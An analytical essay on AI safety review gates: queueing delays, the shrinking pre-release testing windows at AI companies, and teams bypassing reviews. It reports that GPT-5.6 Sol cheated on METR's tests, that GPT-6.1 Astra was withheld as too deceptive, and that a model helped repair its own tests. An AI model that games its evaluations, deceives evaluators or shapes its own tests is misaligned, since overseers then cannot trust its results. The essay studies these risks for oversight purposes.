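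The 6.2-day figure is probably a fairer starting point than four days, because five people can rarely finish a review five times as fast as one. Judging by that figure, a company may lose little by letting its reviewers work individually, as long as any of them can take the next release.

Sharing a queue shortens waits most when the reviewers are busy. In an airport example from Technion, 282 travellers an hour arrive at five counters that can each serve 60 an hour, so the counters are in use 94% of the time. Travellers wait 15.7 minutes on average if each counter has its own line, and 2.85 minutes if all the counters share one. With 150 travellers an hour, the average wait in the shared line is three seconds.

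Federation therefore increases queueing delays, which local reviewers have to offset by doing less work per review. Each of the five groups would have to cut that work by about 31% to match the shared list's 6.2 days, and by 44% to get back to four days. A reviewer who already knows the product might save that much work on a minor update, since nobody has to explain what the product does or which problems came up last time. But local knowledge would save far less work on an evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

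Some evidence suggests that people work faster when they have their own queue. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a hospital emergency department in northern California, using records of about 231,000 patients. Before August 2008, patients waited in a common pool and got a doctor only when a bed was free. Afterwards, part of the department assigned each patient to a doctor on arrival. The average stay fell by 10%, or 32 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The published version of the paper reports a 17% reduction in the average stay and a 9% reduction in waiting time.

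Song and colleagues attribute this to ownership. Doctors with their own patients could see how much work was coming and controlled the beds they needed for it. In the pooled system, a doctor near the end of a shift had a reason to slow down, because somebody else would probably get the next patient. The hospital also lost any benefits of the common pool, so the doctors' own improvement must have been larger than the net gain.

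Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) point out that the standard case for pooling applies when the jobs and the servers are identical and the jobs cannot make decisions. Releases meet neither condition, because they differ enormously and their product teams can see how long the queue is and decide whether to join it. The 20-day result is therefore a warning about how much federation can slow reviews, and a company would need its own figures to know whether it will. Speed is also a less reliable sign of success in safety work. Song and colleagues checked whether the doctors had shortened stays by giving worse care, and ruled it out. A company would find that harder to check for its reviewers, because a risk they missed might not show up for months.

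### What makes AI review slower than the model

Some tests take the same amount of time however many people the company hires. A laboratory study, or a red-teaming exercise with outside experts, may take two weeks. If every release in the original example also needed a ten-day test, and the company could run any number of those tests at once, the average time to a decision would be 14 days instead of four. By Little's law, ten more releases would be in progress. Extra reviewers could shorten only the original four days. To save any of the other ten, the company would have to start the test earlier or make it shorter.

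Starting reviews earlier can mean having to repeat them, because developers often keep training a model while testers work on a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. If the final version behaves differently, the earlier results may no longer apply and the release needs another review. When one review in ten leads to a full repeat, the reviewers face 1.11 reviews a day instead of one, and the average release takes eight days to get through review, twice as long as before. When one in five does, they face 1.25 a day, which is the most they can do, and the queue grows without limit even though the product teams are submitting no more releases than before.

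Launches also tend to come in bunches, because companies time them for conferences or for the week of a competitor's announcement. In the extreme case, all twenty teams submit on the same morning, once every 20 days. Even if every review took exactly 0.8 days, the reviewers would need 16 days to finish them all, and the average release would take 8.4 days to get through review, compared with 0.8 if the teams submitted one a day. Kingman's approximation doesn't cover this case well, because releases that share a launch date don't arrive independently. A late checkpoint can also bunch reviews, by sending every product that uses the model back for review at once.

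The model also treats reviewers as interchangeable, so it can understate delays for releases that need a specialist. One release in ten might need an expert on biological weapons, who takes an average of eight days over each. That expert would be busy 80% of the time, exactly like the rest of the team, but those releases would spend an average of 1/(0.125 − 0.1) = 40 days in review, not counting the expert's holidays. This delay would not show up in the utilisation of the whole team. Outside specialists, such as those Microsoft brings in, add capacity in the fields where reviewers are hardest to find.

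The model also leaves out how reviewers react to a long queue. Song and colleagues describe earlier research on bank employees who skipped steps in approving loans when they were busy, even though this reduced the bank's profits. A safety reviewer under pressure can similarly run fewer tests or rely on the product team's own results. Waiting times would then look acceptable while reviews got weaker, so a short queue is poor evidence that a review team is coping. Working near full capacity can also reduce that capacity by causing staff to leave. According to Technion, high utilisation combined with high pressure leads to very high staff turnover in call centres.

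### How much work AI-written code adds

Programmers now produce much more code than they did two years ago, but this adds to a release gate's workload only if more releases reach it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both code output and releases in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely.

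Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller gains at later stages with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with effort at the current one. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. At a stage where code and human effort start out equally important, this estimate implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only about 26%.

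The study shows that far more code gets written than shipped, but it infers the human bottleneck from that pattern rather than from observing reviewers. Some developers may have had no reason to publish more often. The data also leave out most internal and corporate software, and many GitHub projects have no central review. Still, a 30% increase would bring submissions in the twenty-team example to 1.3 a day, more than the reviewers can handle.

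*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the product. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44.

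Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The changes were also longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Giving every pull request the same attention as before would have taken each reviewer at least twice as much time, so the reviewers could have kept up only if reviews had previously filled less than half of their available time.

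Pull requests got less attention from human reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through on an AI review and automatic approval. The company set this up itself, so it was a change to the review process rather than a bypass.

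Overall waiting times can make human review look faster than it is. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received written comments from a human, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests went through the slower human review.

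The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults that take a long time to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues treat the company's gains as an upper bound because it was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools. They estimate that AI use itself multiplied a typical adopter's output by about 1.5, and that the rest of the doubling came from changes across the whole company. Code review also differs from model evaluation. A company can put hundreds of pull requests into one release and evaluate it once, so doubling the pull requests need not double a safety team's work.

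AI developers' own public code shows a milder version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", a group whose work shows strong signs of automation, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

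Reviewers are also using AI. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. The interviews suggest that people turned to these tools because they had more to review, though the survey cannot prove it.

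## What has happened to testing time at AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic release new models much more often than they did in 2023 or 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, whereas outside testers of recent models have usually had between three days and four weeks. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, in which companies describe a new model's tests and known risks. The evidence is better for outside testers than for the companies' own staff.

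### More releases

The table counts each new version number in OpenAI's and Anthropic's main lines of general-purpose models from the date when anyone outside the company could use it. Models launched together count once. The table leaves out the smallest versions, such as "mini" and "Haiku" models, and models specialized for one task, such as coding.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
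| **OpenAI** | 2 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo) | 2 (GPT-4o, o1) | 6 (GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2) | At least 5 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.2) |
| **Anthropic** | 3 (Claude, Claude 2, Claude 2.1) | 2 (Claude 3, Claude 3.5) | 5 (Claude 3.7, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5) | At least 9 (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5) |

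The two companies together made four releases in 2024, 11 in 2025 and at least 14 in 2026. These counts probably overstate how much testers' work has grown, because many of the newer models are modest updates. Opus 4.8, for example, was less capable overall than a model Anthropic already had. But even a modest update needs some testing, and small changes can have unexpected effects, as the Claude Code instruction did.

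Testing time at Google is harder to measure because the company often lets people use a model for months as a "preview" or "experimental" version before declaring it finished. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out this way, so each has two possible release dates.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains part of the acceleration. Advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, published the system card for GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, and the one for GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after that. Testers who started a six-month study of GPT-5.6 on the day of the preview would still have been working on it when the GPT-6.2 card came out.

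### From months to days

In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. The GPT-4 System Card doesn't say how long each expert had access to the model, so the six-month figure describes the whole testing period rather than any one expert's work.

In 2024 OpenAI ran GPT-4o through the tests in its new Preparedness Framework in one week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Before testing began, the company's leaders had set a May launch date and staff had received invitations to the launch party. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

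The same person said the team prepared for the short window by holding practice runs, booking human evaluators in several cities, and warning the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the stress on staff and promised more time in future.

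The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes other testing by more than 100 outside red teamers, who worked from early March to late June. About ten weeks of this testing came before the launch on 13 May, although the first phase involved only ten people and an early checkpoint.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Eight staff members and outside testers said they had "just days" for evaluations that would previously have taken several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless".

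Testers also complained about what OpenAI was testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had promised to train special versions of its models to see how dangerous a determined user could make them, but had done this only for older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised it for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions and that there was no agreed standard for the special training. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

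### How long outside testers get

Outside testers sometimes publish how long they had access to a model, and these periods are easier to compare than the accounts of anonymous staff. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of them from system cards and testers' reports. miclchen used Claude to do the research and then checked some of the entries. The table gives a selection, with one addition from September 2026. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

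| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
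| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

These periods became much shorter between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, and since then they have varied by model and tester rather than declining steadily. METR, for example, had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with Opus 5.5 two years later. The list may be unrepresentative, because many companies don't say how long their outside testers had.

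Nearly all of these testing periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most methods of evaluating severe risks. GPT-5 came closest. METR got access four weeks, or about 20 working days, before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. In the United States, an order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before other trusted partners get them, but R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) points out that the arrangement is voluntary.

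Even two weeks can leave little time for useful tests. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second one three days later. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after hearing about the bug. The queueing examples also involved repeated reviews, but here the release date left no time for the queue to grow.

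Some testers decide they don't have enough time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule without the assessment.

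Other testers get no access before a release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. METR published six reports on models in partnership with their developers in 2025, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two for 2026. METR also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026, so it may have done as much work while covering fewer releases.

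A staggered release can give testers more time. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited its June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to evaluate the model. This delayed access for most users but did not lengthen the testing period before the first outside use.

### What automated tests can speed up

OpenAI published its revised *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times report. OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" because they can keep up with frequent releases, and it uses slower deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

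A scalable evaluation measures a proxy, something easier to test than the danger itself. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so OpenAI tests whether the model can solve laboratory problems or order materials online. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests, with the most powerful settings and the best available software tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

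If the scores stay low and the Safety Advisory Group asks for nothing more, the quick automated tests may be the only tests of dangerous abilities that the model gets. This saves experts from spending weeks on a harmless update, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the low scores may also prevent the deep dive that would have found it. OpenAI promises deep dives "periodically", without saying how often.

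METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max give an idea of how much labour automation can save. To check whether the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting a bug instead of solving the task, METR had a monitoring program based on GPT-5 read 385 attempts. The program flagged 27, and staff found that 14 of these were real cheating. Staff had to read only 7% of the attempts, though nearly half of the program's warnings were false alarms. The program had caught 95% of the known cheating in an earlier set of examples, so it probably missed a few cases here too.

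Seven months later, METR ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating made the results almost useless. The test estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Running the tests faster on more computers would not have shown which estimate was right.

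Automated tests also become less useful as models get better at them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing tests to track progress in that field. The model also roughly reached the scores Anthropic had used to rule out that a model could automate junior research work, so the company relied on the impressions of people who had used it. These included 16 surveyed employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. When automated tests no longer produce clear results, companies need more expert judgement, which is hard to fit into a shorter testing period.

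### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The 2025 framework also allows for OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a model with a dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but it must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information that supports this claim.

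OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a competitor's model gave anyone working instructions for a serious cyberattack, attackers could use that model, while a strict filter on OpenAI's model would still inconvenience security researchers.

However, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its least careful competitor. A standard "stronger than the competitor's" could still be much weaker than before. A second unsafe model may also add to the danger, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or better at some part of the attack than the first. The condition about overall risk is supposed to rule out such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

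The clause concerns safeguards, so it doesn't directly permit shorter tests. It could add work for the central team, which would have to assess a competitor's model and protections as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI must announce publicly if it uses the clause, so outsiders should know.

### Late documents

A company can finish testing a model on time and still publish the results late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card), and published a short one about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the company had already done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google did not consider the card late, because in its view an experimental release did not yet need one.

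That explanation is less convincing because Google opened the model to paying subscribers on the first day and to free users of the Gemini app within the week. The "experimental" label did not change the risk to those users. Google and other companies had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 on safety testing and transparency.

The delay is weak evidence that Google's safety staff were overloaded. They may have had too many reports to write, but managers may also have decided that the report on an experimental model could wait. If companies published the date each test finished, outsiders could tell a delay in testing from a delay in writing or approving the report.

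Anthropic had a shorter delay with Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every new model more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said in the system card that it had already prepared the report, but published it on 10 February 2026, five days after the launch. People who used the model before then could not examine the company's reasoning first.

### When a model helps to test itself

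The Opus 4.6 system card also reports that staff working "under time pressure" used the model to find bugs in the software that tested it, fix problems and analyse the results. Anthropic warned that a model with harmful goals could influence such tests and that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since Opus 4.6 had helped repair some of the tests Anthropic relied on. Anthropic also had other evidence, including reports from outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings, so its argument doesn't depend entirely on the repaired tests.

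Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that days were not enough time for outside testers. The admission about time pressure supports part of his criticism, but readers still can't tell which results depended on code that nobody had checked.

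In 2025, OpenAI gave METR a different assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, saying that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. METR did not verify this. Companies will probably find it harder to give such assurances as models write more of their software, including their testing software.

### Whether less time means less testing

A company could test for fewer days without missing more faults if it hired more testers or automated their work. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault each day. The chance of finding it within five days is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Over 120 working days, roughly six months, it is more than 99%. But 24 testers working independently for five days also put in 120 days of work, and they have the same chance of finding the fault as one tester working for 120 days.

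Twenty-four testers who start on the same morning may all try the same obvious attacks, whereas one tester with six months can use the first week's failures to plan the second. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests can miss problems that appear over a longer conversation. Developers also need time after a test to fix the problems it found and check that the fixes work.

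Companies can also spread testing over a model's development instead of leaving it to the end. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest score among them for its assessment of dangerous abilities. Its staff therefore had much longer to test the model than outside testers, who saw it only near the end, so the periods in the table may not cover all the testing.

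Three figures would help show whether testing has become weaker: the number of tests a company ran on each model, the hours its staff and outside experts spent on testing, and the number of problems the company fixed before launch. Each can mislead if published alone. The test count can be high because a computer ran thousands of nearly identical tests overnight. Long hours may mean thorough work or an inefficient process. Fewer fixes could mean that the model was better or that the testers missed more.

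OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by publishing how often its deep dives contradict its automated tests. Suppose experts spent weeks on 20 models that had passed the automated tests. Finding no dangerous abilities would support Heidecke's claim about automation, but if five of the models had one, the automated tests would clearly be missing too much. Companies could also count the serious faults that appear in the first few months after a launch and report how many an existing test should have caught.

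Companies sometimes act on what their tests find. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praised the decision but thought the release cycle had become too fast. By November, OpenAI was reporting that its new safety requirements had slowed its releases, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

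## How and why do teams get round a central gate?

A long queue gives a product team a reason to release without waiting for the reviewers. Whether the team does so depends largely on how much each day of delay hurts it and what it stands to lose by skipping the review.

### What waiting costs a team

A simple model with invented figures can illustrate the choice. Suppose each day of delay costs a team $10,000 in lost sales and idle staff. If the team skips the review, the company has a one-in-four chance of finding out, and would then cut the team's budget and bonuses by $400,000. The expected penalty is a quarter of that, or $100,000. The team submits its release only if:

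cost of delay per day × days in review < expected penalty for skipping

In the earlier example of twenty teams sharing one group of reviewers, a release spent an average of four days in review. That delay would cost this team $40,000, so it submits its release. When the teams submitted 20% more releases, the average rose to 20 days. The delay would then cost this team $200,000, so it does better by skipping review.

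The wait for a review has grown fivefold, and so has the smallest penalty that would deter the team from skipping it. When reviews took four days, the company needed to catch only one skipped review in ten, but now that they take 20 days, it has to catch half. If reviews took more than 40 days, the team would skip them even if it were certain to be caught.

Skipping a review also shortens the queue for everyone else. If all twenty teams had the same costs and knew how long reviews took, they would skip just enough reviews to keep the average review time at 10 days, where waiting costs as much as the expected penalty for skipping. The reviewers can finish 1.25 releases a day, and their average is 10 days when they receive 1.15 a day. If the teams produced more than that, they would release the rest without review.

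| Releases ready per day | Submitted | Skipped | Share that skips review | Average days in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 4% | 10 |
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 12% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 23% | 10 |
| 2.0 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 43% | 10 |

A manager who looked only at waiting times could not tell the last four rows apart. The company would see the problem only by comparing the releases its reviewers received with those that reached users.

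Real teams differ more than this. A team racing a competitor might lose $50,000 for each day of delay, so it would start skipping reviews when they took more than two days. It may also have the most users to harm, although a big launch is harder to hide. A review can also benefit a team by catching a fault that would have embarrassed it. If that were worth $50,000 to the team in the example, it would put up with 15 days instead of 10. Many engineers also follow the rules because they think they should, which is not part of the model.

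### How an incident can lengthen the queue

After an incident, companies tend to add checks. Suppose the company in the example responds to a faulty release by adding a step that makes every review 10% longer. With one release arriving a day, the average time in review rises from 4 days to 7.3. If a second incident leads to a step that adds another 10%, the average would rise to 30 days, assuming every team still submitted its releases.

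But the teams start skipping reviews once they take more than 10 days. About one release in 15 would now avoid review, missing the old checks as well as the new ones. If one of those releases caused a third incident, the company might add yet another step.

The extra steps could still be worth it, since the other 14 of every 15 releases get a more thorough review. The company can also avoid the loop by adding an automated test that takes no reviewer time, or by getting better at catching teams that skip review. xAI and OpenAI both promised more checks after incidents in 2025, but neither has published figures showing whether reviews then took longer or whether more teams avoided them.

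### Who bears the cost of speaking up

Interviews with responsible AI staff suggest that delay is usually more visible inside a company than the harm a review prevents. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described their companies as reactive, acting on a problem after bad press or when a regulator took an interest. In the model, this means the expected penalty is low until something goes wrong in public.

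Sanna Ali and colleagues found similar pressures when they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical problems in the metrics their companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

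A product manager may therefore face only a small risk of trouble later for skipping a review, while insisting on one can make a colleague unpopular immediately. Neither study measured how often teams skipped reviews, and people who do ethics work may notice obstacles that product managers would describe differently. Both studies predate the much faster releases of 2025 and 2026, which have probably increased the pressure.

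### How skipping becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually comes to accept something it once treated as a warning. Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers found it easier to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

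Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's rules. The review process was formally intact, but the standard applied in it had shifted. The same could happen at an AI company where every release passes the gate, if reviewers slowly get used to results that would once have worried them.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why people get used to skipping reviews. If each skipped review carries a 2% chance of a visible incident, a team that skips ten has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If the risk were only 0.1% per review, that chance would be 99%. Ten releases without a visible incident are therefore very weak evidence that skipping is safe, since they are only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. But they may feel to the team like proof that the reviews were a waste of time.

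### How the known cases came to light

In five cases, a release or test went ahead without a proper check or despite a warning, and none came to light through a company's routine safety reporting. A former OpenAI employee told a newspaper about one, and staff showed a newspaper their emails about another. In two more, users noticed a chatbot behaving strangely. The fifth appeared in court papers because Twitter was under a federal order that let regulators question its former staff.

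The five cases can't show how often companies skip reviews, because the public record leaves out bypasses that nobody notices and nearly every release that a gate improves or stops. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported an exception, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If Microsoft's product teams had failed to submit five releases that belonged among last year's 450 Sensitive Use cases, outsiders would probably not know.

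### Releasing without submitting

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed records for the board, covering the risks they had found and how they had dealt with them. Microsoft then carried out a separate review of the finished product.

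In the New York Times (Roose, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had run the Indian test without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run a small trial in which some results came from an early GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although it approved it later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article has only the denial.

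Microsoft's GPT-4 test was a bypass because the rules required the joint board to review it first. Microsoft has not explained why it happened. The engineers may have thought that a small trial did not count as a release. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (Madhyamam, 2026) says the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, that explanation is less likely. The test would still be a bypass rather than an override, because the joint board had not reviewed it.

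Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Approval after the fact can't protect people who have already used the model, and other teams learn from it that skipping a review carries almost no penalty.

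Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in May 2026 as a witness called by Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

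Campbell's point about precedent is close to Vaughan's. Skipping a review of a fairly harmless model does little immediate damage, but the people involved learn that they can skip one and may do so again with a much more dangerous model. But if companies never let low-risk trials go ahead quickly, their reviewers will have less time for the dangerous models. A company can allow such trials openly by writing an exemption into its rules, so that a product team doesn't have to decide for itself which reviews matter.

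Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which also used GPT-4, in February 2023. According to Shaw, a predecessor of the safety board did review and approve the model this time. But OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. It did give such responses, including telling one journalist that it wanted to be human. If both accounts are right, the model was formally approved, but Microsoft did not heed OpenAI's warning.

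### When the owner sets the deadline

Former employees gave rare sworn accounts of Twitter's launch of a new subscription in November 2022, though the case concerned privacy and security rather than AI. In May 2022 Twitter had paid $150 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising. The settlement also required Twitter to examine the privacy and security risks of new products.

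Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and wanted a new version of its Twitter Blue subscription that would let anyone buy the blue check mark, which Twitter had previously given to people whose identity it had verified. The Verge reported at the time that staff had until 7 November to finish it or lose their jobs. The subscription launched on 9 November. In a September 2023 court filing, the government cited former employees' testimony that Twitter launched it too quickly for the security and privacy review to follow the company's normal process.

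This was a bypass even though the pressure came from the top, because Musk had no complete set of findings to override. According to the filing, the staff had no time to do the review properly.

The incentive model fits this case unusually well. An engineer who waited for the review risked being fired within days, while the company would pay any fine for breaking the FTC's order, probably years later. Even another $150 million penalty would have done little to change that engineer's choice. Twitter's heads of security, privacy and compliance resigned around the time of the launch. In an internal message published by The Verge, a company lawyer warned that engineers would have to "self-certify" that they were complying with the FTC's rules.

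Twitter, by then renamed X, accused the FTC of bias and of making excessive demands. In July 2023 it asked a federal court to end or change the order and to stop the agency from questioning Musk, but the court refused that November. Twitter had suspended the new subscription within days of its launch, after buyers used their check marks to impersonate companies such as the drug maker Eli Lilly. A full privacy review might not have prevented the impersonation, which is a different kind of risk.

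### Calling a release exempt or low-risk

A team can also avoid a thorough review by describing its release as something that doesn't need one. For example, a team in a hurry might answer Microsoft's risk questions by describing an agent as a search tool. The team may believe this description if it considers the agent's ability to send emails a minor feature.

Splitting a release into smaller ones can also bypass a review. If the rules require a review only when a model's score on some test rises by more than 10%, ten updates that each raise the score by 5% would raise it by 63% in total without triggering one. The developers may not intend to avoid review, since frequent small updates are now common. To prevent this, a company has to compare each new version with the last one it reviewed, rather than the last one it released.

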